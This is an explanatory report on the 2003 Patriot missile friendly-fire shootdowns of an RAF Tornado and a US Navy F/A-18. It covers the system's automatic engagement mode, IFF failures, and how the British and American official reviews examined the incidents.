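# The official reviews of the 2003 Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns and what the US Army did with them

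## How does a Patriot battery decide to fire, and what was it sent to do in Iraq?

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based weapon against aircraft and missiles. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq (which the US called Operation Iraqi Freedom, or OIF), Patriot crews shot down two aircraft from their own side, a Royal Air Force Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three people aboard. The military calls such an attack fratricide. A British board of inquiry, the US Army, US Central Command, a Defense Science Board task force and researchers at the Army Research Laboratory all examined what went wrong. Their findings mainly concern how the weapon works and the job commanders gave it in 2003.

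The Army fielded Patriot in January 1984 to shoot down aircraft. Upgrades from 1988 added a limited ability to hit tactical ballistic missiles (TBMs), short-range weapons such as the Scuds that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. According to John Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), crews have used the system mainly against such missiles since that war. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and later led the laboratory's study of the shootdowns. His public writing on the system's automation is unusually detailed, but he also has a stake in the argument because he had urged caution about the automatic mode long before 2003.

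### The battery, its crew and its battalion

The battery, which the Army also calls a fire unit, is the smallest Patriot unit that can fight alone. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a handbook chapter from before the PAC-3 missile entered service, lists the battery's main parts as one radar, a control van, a power plant, a set of antenna masts and eight launchers. The radar searches the sky, follows targets and helps guide the battery's missiles. Other systems needed nine radars to do this work, according to the U.S. Army's 1987 manual. Each launcher holds four of the older PAC-2 missiles or sixteen PAC-3s, and the crew operates it remotely by fibre-optic cable or radio.

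White's *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats*, a feature for US Air Forces Central, describes a crew of three in the van, which is called the Engagement Control Station (ECS): a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a communications specialist. In the crews that the U.S. Army's *MOS 14E* (2019) describes, the officer authorises a shot and an enlisted operator launches the missile.

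A battalion supervises its batteries from a similar van, the Information and Coordination Central (ICC). The van has two consoles, one for the tactical director, the officer who directs the air battle, and one for an assistant. A panel between them shows the status of every battery in the battalion.

Battalions have several kinds of data link for exchanging information with their brigade and the Air Force, but batteries, according to the U.S. Army handbook, have only Patriot's internal link. A battery crew therefore sees only what its own radar detects and what the battalion passes down, a limit that matters a good deal for what happened in 2003. A tactical control officer whom White interviewed described her crew as "very heavily reliant on communication". Higher headquarters tell the crew what is a threat, and the same channel helps stop it from firing at friendly aircraft or at radar tracks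 that don't correspond to a real object.

### From radar echo to launch

When the radar detects something, the computer in the van opens a track, a running record of an object the radar appears to have found. Classification then labels the track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (ARM), which homes in on radar emissions and so threatens the battery itself. Identification labels the track as friendly, hostile or unknown.

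The rules of engagement come next, and specify which tracks a crew may fire at and on whose authority. If the rules permit a shot and the battery decides to fire, the computer sends a launch command to a selected launcher. The radar picks up the outgoing missile and exchanges data with it in flight. A PAC-2 follows commands until it is near its target, where its own seeker takes over part of the tracking and a proximity fuse detonates the warhead. A PAC-3 must hit its target directly, and turns on its own seeker for the last part of the flight.

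In the diagram of this cycle in Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the radar and computer detect and classify a track. The crew is then supposed to add outside information and context, decide whether the track is hostile and a valid target, and apply the rules of engagement. How much of this the crew can do depends on the time available, which is usually short. One soldier in White's article said it could be as little as 30 seconds.

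In 2003, authority over Patriot fire was split between an air commander and a land commander. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a public summary of the Royal Air Force board's findings, the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, under a US Air Force general, had tactical control of all air defence. The land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Army's ground-based air defence. Hawley's shorthand, that Patriot units work under the operational control of the Air Force, omits the land commander's role. Regardless of the chain of command, crews had one standing permission under the rules, which was to fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile.

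### Identification friend or foe

The main electronic aid to identifying aircraft is a radio exchange called identification friend or foe (IFF). An interrogator on the ground or in another aircraft sends a signal, and a transponder on the aircraft being identified replies automatically. The Ministry of Defence counts five modes, which can work in parallel or alone. The two that matter for the events of 2003 are Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft over Iraq used, and Mode 4, which is encrypted and so should be much harder for an enemy to fake.

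A battery can use an identification mode only if it has the codes for that mode and the aircraft's equipment is working. A second mode helps only if both the battery and the aircraft can use it. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is poor evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder also gives no valid reply.

Missiles also give no IFF response, because they carry no transponder. According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot picked out hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, "including the lack of an IFF response". Classification and identification were therefore not independent checks. A friendly aircraft whose transponder failed would lose its best proof of being friendly and also look a little more like a missile.

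### What happens if the operator does nothing

Patriot has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after a person authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires at a qualifying track unless a person stops it. Hawley's diagram shows that an operator can still abort the missile in flight.

Identification has a separate setting, which the U.S. Army's 1987 manual lists as automatic or manual, so letting the computer label tracks is a different decision from letting it fire at them. Firing also depends on whether the launchers are set to "ready" or "standby". A battery in automatic mode will not fire while all its launchers are on standby. If one launcher is switched to ready, the system will fire at a qualifying track, even though nobody has changed the mode.

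Switching a Patriot battery from semi-automatic to automatic mode greatly changes the operator's work. The operator is part of every engagement in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the job becomes supervisory control, which means watching an automated process and intervening when it goes wrong. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, describe the switch as trading control to the computer. The change is far larger than the single step between the modes suggests on Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which the paper reproduces. Semi-automatic mode fits level five fairly well, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and automatic mode fits level six fairly well, where the computer gives the operator a limited time to veto.

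Hawley considers Patriot's semi-automatic mode only slightly more automated than Hawk, the Army missile system that preceded it. He sees the automatic mode as a sharp break, and mostly an all-or-none one, because it gave the crew few points at which they could influence the engagement logic short of stopping it.

### Where the automatic mode came from

The usual justification for automatic mode is that some ballistic missiles leave a crew very little time to respond. Crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage a FROG-7, a short-range Iraqi rocket, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, which draws on a history by the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, the headquarters in charge of the Patriots in Iraq. Even Hawley, who is no enthusiast for automatic mode, considers ballistic-missile engagements too complex and too brief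 for a person to take part in each step, and he thinks a large salvo could overwhelm a crew that tried. According to Hawley and colleagues, Patriot units engaged ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars in a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode".

The need for speed against ballistic missiles does not fully explain why Patriot has an automatic mode, because it had the mode before it could hit such missiles. Hawley once asked a systems engineer at the prime contractor where the engagement-control algorithms came from, and the engineer said they were adapted from Safeguard. Safeguard was the first operational US anti-ballistic-missile system, deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop Soviet nuclear warheads. Once an operator had permission to begin, its computer controlled most of the battle. According to Hawley, Patriot got the automatic mode because Safeguard's logic was available and because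 the mode might have been needed in some Cold War situations. When the Army first fielded Patriot, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode.

The claim that the two systems' code had a common ancestor is plausible, and Hawley was working on Patriot at the time, but it rests on one engineer's remark that he recalled decades later, and he cites no design document. His argument about the systems' surroundings does not depend on it. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where the tolerance for error was enormous. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar returns, where a wrong classification is more likely and harder to excuse.

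### "Automatic" and "autonomous"

The sources use the word "autonomous" in two unrelated senses. Hawley calls a system autonomous if it runs without human guidance or any ability to intervene, and describes Patriot in automatic mode as "near-autonomous" because the crew can still step in. The Ministry of Defence's summary lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the factors in the loss of the Tornado, meaning that the battery was fighting without its normal voice and data links to battalion headquarters.

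The two conditions are independent. An isolated battery can be in semi-automatic mode, with a person authorising every shot, and a fully connected battery can be in automatic mode. Early press coverage blurred the distinction. FlightGlobal's report on the British findings said that missing communications equipment had restricted the battery to "autonomous mode", which sounds like a setting the crew could select. The equipment was still on its way to the Gulf, and its absence did not affect which engagement mode the crew selected.

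### The mission in 2003

The clearest public statement of Patriot's role in Iraq is a short summary of a classified report by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice. According to the summary, Patriot's role was to defend against tactical ballistic missiles. It was not assigned to shoot down aircraft, but it did have a self-defence role against anti-radiation missiles.

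Crews who kept to that mission had no reason to fire at anything they believed to be an aircraft, friendly or hostile. A coalition jet was in danger mainly if it appeared on the screen as one of the two kinds of missile, as happened in both shootdowns. Classification therefore mattered more in Iraq than it would have in a war where Patriot was also used against enemy aircraft.

The Defense Science Board counts up to 40 US Patriot fire units and 22 from four coalition nations in the deployment, though elsewhere in the same summary it rounds the total to 60. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists 41 active-duty Army batteries and 13 coalition ones. Neither source explains the difference, which may come from counting on different dates or from different definitions of which allied units took part. According to a U.S. Army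 unit history, the 32nd Command sent more than 80% of the Patriot force, with over 6,500 soldiers. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties above them. The Arms Control Association reports that the radars regularly malfunctioned in the harsh conditions until two days before the invasion, and that the manufacturer, Raytheon, had to send engineers to the field.

### How well the missile defence worked

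Patriot did well against ballistic missiles, its assigned target. The Defense Science Board found that crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot's protection. The task force declared eight of those engagements successes because enough other sensors had observed them, and it judged the ninth a probable success. None of the attacking ballistic missiles caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces. The U.S. Army claims nine successes out of nine, without the qualification. According to the Arms Control Association, PAC-3 missiles made two of the nine kills and older PAC-2 missiles made the other seven.

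The dispute at the time was less about Patriot's nine intercepts than about how many missiles to count them against. Iraq fired at least 23. *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) quotes Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group. Using the Army's own figures, she subtracted the nine intercepts, one missile that blew up after launch and four that were out of range, and concluded that Patriot should have intercepted the remaining nine but had not. Her conclusion goes too far. The Army's history, as the Arms Control Association reads it, implies that crews let at least three missiles go because their trajectories threatened nothing. The 23 also include cruise missiles, which fly low under power and which radars can miss or confuse with aircraft, and Patriot shot down none of them. In *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), Samson describes two that flew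 below the radar's view, one of which landed outside Camp Commando in Kuwait. Nine out of nine is therefore a fair score for ballistic missiles aimed at defended areas, but it is misleading as a measure of Patriot's performance against everything Iraq launched.

The targets were also fairly easy. Iraq fired no Scuds in 2003. According to Samson, Patriot faced Ababil-100s and al-Samoud-2s, which were slower. The Defense Science Board concedes that these missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had. But it says they were still "somewhat stressing" for the crews because of their short range, the large areas to protect and the wish to intercept at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads. Overall, it judges the missile defence "a substantial success".

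Hawley counts eleven engagements by US Patriot units in the war. Nine were against these missiles, and the other two were against the Tornado and the F/A-18.

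## What happened in the 2003 incidents?

### The Tornado, 22 March

The first aircraft lost was Tornado GR4A ZG710, which was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait with a pilot and a navigator aboard. It was the second of a pair of Tornados in a larger group of coalition aircraft. According to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, it had been on a mission against Republican Guard targets near Baghdad. Nearly everything else on the public record about the flight comes from the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF board's findings. The board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses.

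Accounts date the shootdown to either 22 or 23 March because it happened at 23:48 Greenwich time on 22 March, which was 02:48 the next morning in Kuwait.

Several people checked the Tornado's IFF equipment that night, although no check after take-off could have shown whether it worked. Before the engines started, ground crew tested Mode 4, the encrypted mode, and it passed. They didn't test the other modes because the procedures at the time didn't require it. An RAF Regiment Rapier missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft logged no fault with this one, which is weaker evidence than a logged reply. The navigator checked the IFF switches at the appropriate times in flight, and the crew confirmed the settings again on the way back into Kuwaiti airspace, but correct settings don't prove that a transponder is replying. The board found no firm evidence that ZG710 answered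 any interrogation during the mission, and concluded that the IFF had a fault that the crew didn't know about.

A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. It had no communications equipment of its own and could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation for a Dallas television station, identifies the unit as Charlie Battery, under the Army's 11th air defence brigade.

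The Tornado's pilot began his descent towards Ali Al Salem. The battery's radar was tracking the aircraft, and the symbol on the crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The battery interrogated the track and got no response. Its Mode 4 interrogator was working, but the battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. The missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and instantly killed both men aboard, before either had started to eject.

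The Ministry of Defence doesn't give times for the symbol, the interrogation and the launch, so the order of events is better established than the intervals between them. It also doesn't say which engagement mode the battery was in, and the public evidence doesn't settle the question. The ministry writes that the crew "launched the missile" after deciding whether to engage, which suggests that a person chose to fire, as in semi-automatic mode. But Hawley writes that commanders afterwards looked for a way to let Patriot "remain in automatic engagement mode", which suggests that automatic was the usual setting at the time.

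US Central Command, which ran the war, came to similar main conclusions. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that it found the Tornado's IFF had failed, Patriot had misidentified the aircraft, and the Patriot crew had fired in what it believed was self-defence.

Riggs's report is the one account that differs. It cites Army sources who said the battery's display had shown the Tornado as a cruise missile, but elsewhere it says both downed jets appeared as ballistic missiles. The British finding that the Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile is much better supported. The Defense Science Board also says one of the two aircraft was classified as an anti-radiation missile, and the other as a ballistic missile.

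### The F-16, 24 March

In the next incident, a US Air Force F-16 fired at a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf, in Iraq, after the battery's radar had locked on to the jet. To a pilot, a lock-on means that a radar is tracking the aircraft closely enough to guide a missile at it. Dewitte (2003), in *U.S. F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery in friendly fire incident*, identifies the aircraft as an F-16CJ, a version equipped to attack air-defence radars, on its way to a mission near Baghdad. Its pilot fired an AGM-88, an American anti-radiation missile, which hit the Patriot radar. Two nights earlier, a Patriot crew had fired at a friendly aircraft because it appeared to be an anti-radiation missile.

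The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. A US defence official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) explained that the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery.

The F-16 incident almost certainly happened on 24 March, though some sources point to 25 March. According to Fox News, a Central Command spokesman announced it on Tuesday 25 March and said it had happened on Monday. The official cited in Dawn also said Monday. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* gives the later date, perhaps because someone confused the day of the announcement with the day of the event. UPI (2003) also implies 25 March, but only because it wrongly dates the Tornado shootdown to 24 March and puts the F-16 incident a day later.

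Two other accounts are consistent with 24 March for the F-16 incident, although they count from different dates for the Tornado's loss. *The Washington Post*, as quoted in *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces -- Again* (2003), put the F-16 incident one day after the loss, which is correct if the loss is dated 23 March, as it was in Kuwait. A news story reposted in *Nathan Dennis White* (2004), a memorial page for the Navy pilot killed in April, put it two days after, counting from 22 March.

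It is harder to establish how close the battery came to firing. The Post reported that it was preparing to fire. UPI, citing the same newspaper, said the crew had taken cover from incoming artillery and left the system in automatic mode. If so, nobody was at the controls to stop an engagement. But this is a second-hand press report from the first weeks of the war, and Central Command's spokesman confirmed only the lock-on. Pilots also knew of Patriot lock-ons that didn't lead to a launch. One F-16 pilot quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* complained that the batteries "were locking us up on a regular basis".

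According to Trench Art, the Air Force's position was that the pilot who fired didn't know the radar belonged to a Patriot. The Defense Science Board similarly describes the target as a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system".

### Two incidents or three?

The Defense Science Board counts three fratricide incidents involving Patriot. The Army Research Laboratory counts two because it leaves out the F-16 incident. The two organizations agree about what happened.

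The board counted every case involving Patriot, whether a Patriot crew fired or came under fire. This matches its assignment, since SpaceNews reports that a Pentagon official commissioned the panel in June 2003 after "two fatal accidents and one close call". The F-16's attack also fits the ordinary military meaning of fratricide, because an American pilot fired on an American unit.

The laboratory counts only engagements in which Patriot fired. US Patriot units had eleven, two of them against friendly aircraft, from which Hawley calculates a fratricide rate of 18%. The F-16 is excluded because no Patriot crew fired at it. The Defense Science Board's count of three includes the F-16, so dividing it by Hawley's eleven would overstate the rate.

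The U.S. Army's public statement of December 2004 lists two incidents of fratricide and then the F-16 as "a third incident", without specifying whether that was also fratricide. Early press reports were less precise. CBS News called the loss of the F/A-18 the third known time that a Patriot had failed to tell friend from enemy. That counts the F-16 case as an identification failure, which it may have been, but a lock-on alone doesn't show that.

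### Launchers on standby

Commanders changed how Patriot units operated between the Tornado's loss and the next shootdown. Soon after the loss, Group Captain Simon Dobb, a British commander, said the Americans had quickly re-evaluated Patriot's rules of engagement, but he didn't say what had changed. According to UPI, he assured his crews that there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement".

According to Hawley, batteries stayed in automatic mode but switched their launchers to standby, which kept the system from firing. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before it fired.

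The arrangement also changed the effect of a routine order. Bringing a launcher to ready only prepares it in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode, with a qualifying track already on the display, it removes the last obstacle to a launch. A tactical director who wanted time to think had to keep the launchers on standby or take the batteries out of automatic mode before ordering the launchers to ready.

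Riggs, whose television crew was embedded with a Patriot battalion, the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, saw no change in the rules of engagement. This doesn't contradict Hawley, because launcher status is separate from the rules about what a crew may shoot, and because the television crew left the battery involved before the events of 2 April. The sources who told Riggs about that night also describe launchers that were not ready to fire until an officer gave an order.

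### The F/A-18, 2 April

Lieutenant Nathan White, who was 30, flew an F/A-18C Hornet from the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. In his last email home, quoted by UPI, he described the "airborne highways" that kept coalition aircraft away from one another and from the Army's Patriot batteries. On the night of 2 April he was returning from a mission with his squadron commander, who was flying another F/A-18. They flew over the Karbala area, where Patriots were protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division as it advanced towards Baghdad.

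In Hawley's account, the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, with their launchers on standby. The system then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. At battalion headquarters, the tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries ready in case he decided to engage. But because they were in automatic mode, his order amounted to an order to fire, and the first available launcher engaged the track. According to Hawley, the tactical director either didn't know this would happen or didn't remember it under pressure.

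Riggs published a similar account in February 2004, almost thirteen years before Hawley's. His unnamed Army sources identify the unit that fired as Echo Battery of the 5th Battalion. Its display showed what looked like a highly credible ballistic missile, tracked by several batteries, launched from Iraq and predicted to hit Echo's own position. The battalion's control station, the ICC, also showed the missile, along with another track it had labelled unknown. Seconds before the predicted impact, an officer in the ICC ordered Echo to bring its launchers up, which started an automated launch of two missiles.

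An operator might have caught the mistake by calling up further data on the track, including whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft. According to Riggs's sources, the missiles were launching before anyone had checked this data.

White radioed that he had seen two launches. His father, Dennis White, later said Navy officials had told him that Nathan saw two white flashes in his night-vision goggles and tried to evade the missiles, but they destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds, according to *Nathan Dennis White*. UPI reports that this happened six seconds after his radio call. The Navy believed that both missiles had hit the aircraft.

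The display in Echo's control station showed a destroyed ballistic missile, and the crew celebrated. For ten days the Navy thought White might have ejected and gone into hiding or been captured, until searchers recovered his body from a lake near Karbala on 12 April. Two days later Central Command announced that a Patriot had probably shot him down.

The squadron commander's aircraft was still flying after the launch. According to Riggs's sources, the display at Alpha Battery, about 100 miles south of Echo, changed that aircraft's symbol from unknown to a ballistic missile. Alpha had orders to launch. Its officers were further to the rear than Echo's and so had more time, which they used to examine the track's flight data before deciding to hold fire. Riggs is the only source for this near miss, and neither the laboratory's count nor the Defense Science Board's includes it.

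### Central Command's version

Central Command published a summary of its findings in December 2004. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the summary describes mistakes at two batteries and at the battalion's control station. One battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and told the control station, which designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front also mistook the jet for a missile, and its crew decided that it was aimed at their battery and the unit they were defending.

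Each report seemed to confirm the others. According to the summary, operators at all three places became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The ICC then ordered the launch of two missiles, according to the Post.

This last step appears to conflict with Hawley's account, in which the tactical director never meant to order a launch. The conflict may come partly from the newspaper's paraphrase. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a website's reworked copy of a news report from the same week, quotes the summary directly. In that quotation, the ICC "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", and two missiles followed. It also mentions a violation of the proper procedures for obtaining launch status. The quotation needs some caution because the site rewrites the articles it copies, but it matches Hawley's and Riggs's accounts,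 in which the ICC also changed the status of the launchers immediately before the missiles left.

There is less support for Hawley's claim about what the tactical director intended. Central Command's summary, as quoted on the same site, describes staff who "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests that they meant to shoot. Hawley's team had read documents from the official inquiries and interviewed knowledgeable people, but he doesn't say how he knows what the officer intended. By his account, the Army board criticised the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement, not for ordering it, which would support his claim. Neither press report of the summary mentions automatic mode, so readers would not learn from them how an order about launcher status could fire a missile.

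The accounts agree about the order, the launch and White's death, but they also differ over what the radars had detected. According to Central Command's summary, the batteries were tracking White's aircraft and mistook it for a missile. Hawley also described the event in 2007 as the misclassification of an F/A-18. But in his later account, the reported missile was a false track that corresponded to nothing in the sky, and White's aircraft happened to be close to where it appeared. The interceptor was a PAC-3, and its seeker had no ballistic missile to find, so it homed on the F/A-18.

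Recorded data from the battalion might have decided between them. According to Riggs, none of its electronic data recorders was working that night.

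## Who investigated, and how much could each review establish?

Investigators had different evidence for the two shootdowns. The British had the Tornado's data recorder and wreckage. If Riggs's sources are right that none of the battalion's recorders was working, the Americans who examined the F/A-18 shootdown had to rely much more on what people remembered. The Defense Science Board task force, which looked at both cases, warned that there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure".

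Secrecy also limits what outsiders can check. At least six British and American bodies looked into Patriot's friendly-fire incidents, and most published a short summary or nothing. Only the Army Research Laboratory published its analysis at length, but it began work more than a year after the events and did not try to reconstruct them.

### The British board

The Ministry of Defence used boards of inquiry to examine all four incidents in which friendly fire killed British personnel during the war. The boards had to find out what happened and recommend ways to prevent a repeat. The Tornado board worked in parallel with the US Army's investigations, and the two sides shared information openly. According to the Ministry of Defence, the board could not have formed such an accurate picture without the US Army's help.

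The acknowledgement also shows how much the board depended on the Americans. The Tornado's recorder held data about the aircraft, but the board presumably had to rely on American witnesses and data to learn what the Patriot crew saw on their display and which IFF codes they had loaded.

The ministry aimed to finish such inquiries within 14 weeks of an incident, but this one took 12 months, according to the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* (2007), by the House of Commons committee that scrutinises government spending. The board had to wait for a study of the aircraft's IFF by QinetiQ, a British defence research company, and had trouble getting technical data from the United States in a format that British systems could use. Publication took another two months while the ministry notified the next of kin.

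Even so, the Tornado inquiry was the quickest of the four from incident to publication, as each of the others took more than two and a half years. One of those inquiries concerned an American A-10's attack on a British vehicle, and the ministry spent months trying to persuade the United States to declassify its own report.

The public summary of the Tornado inquiry, published in May 2004, is six pages long. It lists eight contributory factors without ranking them, and the evidence behind them varies in strength. The physical evidence about how the two men died was conclusive. The board inferred the IFF fault and offered a power failure only as the most likely explanation. Other findings concern what would have happened in different circumstances. For example, the board thought a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, which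 is a reasonable expert judgement but not one that flight recorder data could confirm.

Five of the eight factors were about Patriot, over which the RAF had no authority. The board made 12 recommendations, of which the ministry published five, and the head of RAF Strike Command added three more. The published recommendations cover the Tornado's IFF, airspace planning and liaison between headquarters, and none directly changes anything about Patriot. The board came closest by recommending that the American investigators receive its full report and that British liaison officers at Central Command follow up on what the Americans did.

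### The American investigations

The American investigators are harder to identify. The British summary mentions a US Board of Officers and a US Safety Board. Hawley writes of several boards of inquiry and, elsewhere, of a single Army board. Central Command also had an investigation board, at least for the Tornado. The public accounts don't explain how these bodies were related, or whether Central Command gathered its own evidence or reviewed what the Army had collected.

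The Army board's reports remain classified, and the public knows their wording mostly through Hawley, who quoted phrases from them in a 2007 paper. He says in a note that quoted terms without a citation come from the classified reports, but he doesn't identify which report each term comes from, so readers can't tell whether a given criticism applied to the Tornado, the F/A-18 or both. They also can't see the text surrounding the phrases he selected.

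Central Command announced its findings on the Tornado in May 2004, the same month as the British. It didn't publish a summary on the F/A-18 until 10 December, more than 20 months after Nathan White's death. A spokeswoman told The Washington Post that General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, had asked for a review of the findings, but she didn't know the outcome. She said the summary came out on a Friday evening because Central Command had to notify the family first.

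The Post pointed out that the summary didn't explain how operators had mistaken an aircraft's radar profile for that of a faster missile. Central Command had therefore told the public who made the mistakes on 2 April, but not why.

The Arms Control Association reported that the Army Inspector General, which conducts internal inspections and inquiries for the Army's leadership, was examining Patriot's performance while Central Command investigated the two shootdowns. Colonel Michael Rhoden briefed the Defense Science Board task force on an "Army Inspector General Investigation" at its meeting on 29 and 30 October 2003. The study's findings don't appear to be public, and it isn't clear whether the study was separate from the Army board's work or part of it.

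The task force also heard a briefing on an Air Force friendly-fire investigation at that meeting. The briefing's title doesn't specify the incident, but it was probably the F-16's attack on the Patriot radar.

The 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command's history of the war is a different kind of source because the command was describing its own performance. Its chief of staff, Colonel Charles Anderson, wrote that critics of Patriot's lethality "should be forever silenced". But the command also acknowledged that electronic interference could have contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. Because the command had good reason to defend Patriot, this admission is stronger evidence than its praise for the system.

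### The Defense Science Board task force

The task force had a wider assignment than the accident boards. According to the Defense Science Board's *DSB Newsletter* (2005), the acting under secretary of defense for acquisition and the director of Defense Systems sponsored it. They asked it to assess Patriot's performance in Iraq, including logistics, doctrine, training and personnel management, and to understand the causes of all the fratricide incidents. The task force also had to judge whether the Army could build the lessons into the development of Patriot and its planned successor, the Medium Extended Air Defense System.

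The task force ran from August 2003 to June 2004. Its chairmen were Michael Williams, a retired Marine general, and William Delaney of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre. The eight other members included a retired Army general at General Dynamics, people from other defence companies and three consultants. None of them listed Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, as an employer.

The task force met seven times and heard about 40 briefings. The published list of briefings includes none by members of the crews involved, so the task force appears to have mainly assessed other people's accounts of the shootdowns.

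Many of those accounts came from the Army office responsible for developing and buying air and missile defence systems. Michael Eison, who worked there and was also the task force's government adviser, gave five of the seven briefings at the first meeting. He covered the available data, Patriot's performance against missiles, the state of the friendly-fire investigations and the lessons so far. Raytheon gave its own briefing on Patriot's performance in December, and in March 2004 a consultant to the Army office presented an additional assessment of the F/A-18 shootdown.

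The task force did hear from people with less at stake in the programme, including the Inspector General's office, the Air Force and Central Command. An analyst from the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, also briefed it three times.

The review's reliance on the programme office matters most where its conclusions suited that office, as with its favourable verdict on missile defence. That verdict rests partly on data from other sensors, which reduces the concern. The review's criticism of Patriot's software, displays and operating protocol is more persuasive, because the members reached it even after hearing at length from the people who had developed and bought the system.

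Only fragments of the full report are public so far. Hawley dates its recommendations to November 2004, but the board's January 2005 newsletter lists the final report as still awaiting approval for release. The summary released that month has three pages of text, plus appendices. Hawley prints two unclassified extracts from the full report, but both are recommendations, with no information about the evidence behind them.

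### The Army Research Laboratory's study

The laboratory's study began with an email in 2004 from Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss in Texas, the home of the Army's air defence school. According to Hawley, Vane asked how to make operators vigilant at the right moment in a job that consisted of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". When Hawley and the laboratory's human-factors director went to see him, Vane said operators lacked vigilance, lacked awareness of what their displays showed and had an "absolute trust in automation".

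This became the Patriot Vigilance project. Vane wanted to know how the air defence branch had got into a position where incidents like the two shootdowns were almost inevitable. He didn't want another detailed analysis of the shootdowns themselves, which the boards of inquiry had already provided.

The team spent most of the summer and autumn of 2004 on the first phase. They read papers from the boards of inquiry, interviewed knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and watched Patriot training and operations. Hawley doesn't say whether any of the people they interviewed had been on duty during the shootdowns. The team briefed Vane in October and published a supporting technical report on automation and supervisory control in 2005.

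The team used established methods for case studies and for investigating human error, but ran no experiment. They presented their results in what they called a logic model, a diagram of the causes leading to the shootdowns, from design decisions, through unacknowledged faults and the branch's culture, training and staffing, to the crews' misplaced reliance on the system. Hawley describes the model as explanatory in a broad, conceptual way rather than a narrow, technical one.

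A diagram like this can show that an explanation fits the known facts, but not how much each cause contributed or whether the shootdowns would still have happened if one cause had been absent. With only two cases to explain, several different diagrams might fit equally well.

The team may also have found what it expected to find. Vane had named misplaced trust in automation as a concern at the start, and Hawley had warned about it in an unpublished 1992 paper. When the study concluded that crews had relied too much on automation, Hawley noted that these were "the very concerns" Vane had raised.

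But the study went beyond Vane's diagnosis. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, notes in *Machine Failing* (2024) that although the project was named after operators' vigilance, the team ended by warning against blaming operators too much. They traced the problem to developers, testers, trainers and commanders. Hawley also wrote that the specialists responsible for considering soldiers' performance in Patriot's design, himself included, had missed the most important problems for 20 years.

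The laboratory's work is a poor source for the exact sequence of events. In 2007, for example, Hawley put the decision time in the Tornado engagement at less than ten seconds, whereas the RAF board said the crew had about one minute. The two figures might measure different intervals, but Hawley mentions his only in passing, in a discussion of ballistic missiles, and doesn't explain it. The British figure is better to use because the RAF board was investigating that engagement directly.

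Officials later extended the project twice. The second phase produced guidance on design and training, and in the third the team became involved in testing new Patriot software. Hawley's 2007 paper began when the Army manager responsible for Patriot requirements asked how specialists had missed so much in more than 20 years of work on the system. To answer this, the team reviewed two decades of assessments and test reports, which gave them evidence from before the shootdowns that was less open to hindsight than later recollections.

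### How far the reviews confirm one another

The reviews agree on many points, but they did not gather their evidence independently. The RAF and the US Army shared their evidence, the task force received briefings on the American investigations, and the laboratory read the boards' papers. When all four reviews reach the same conclusion, they are therefore closer to four expert readings of overlapping files than to four separate investigations.

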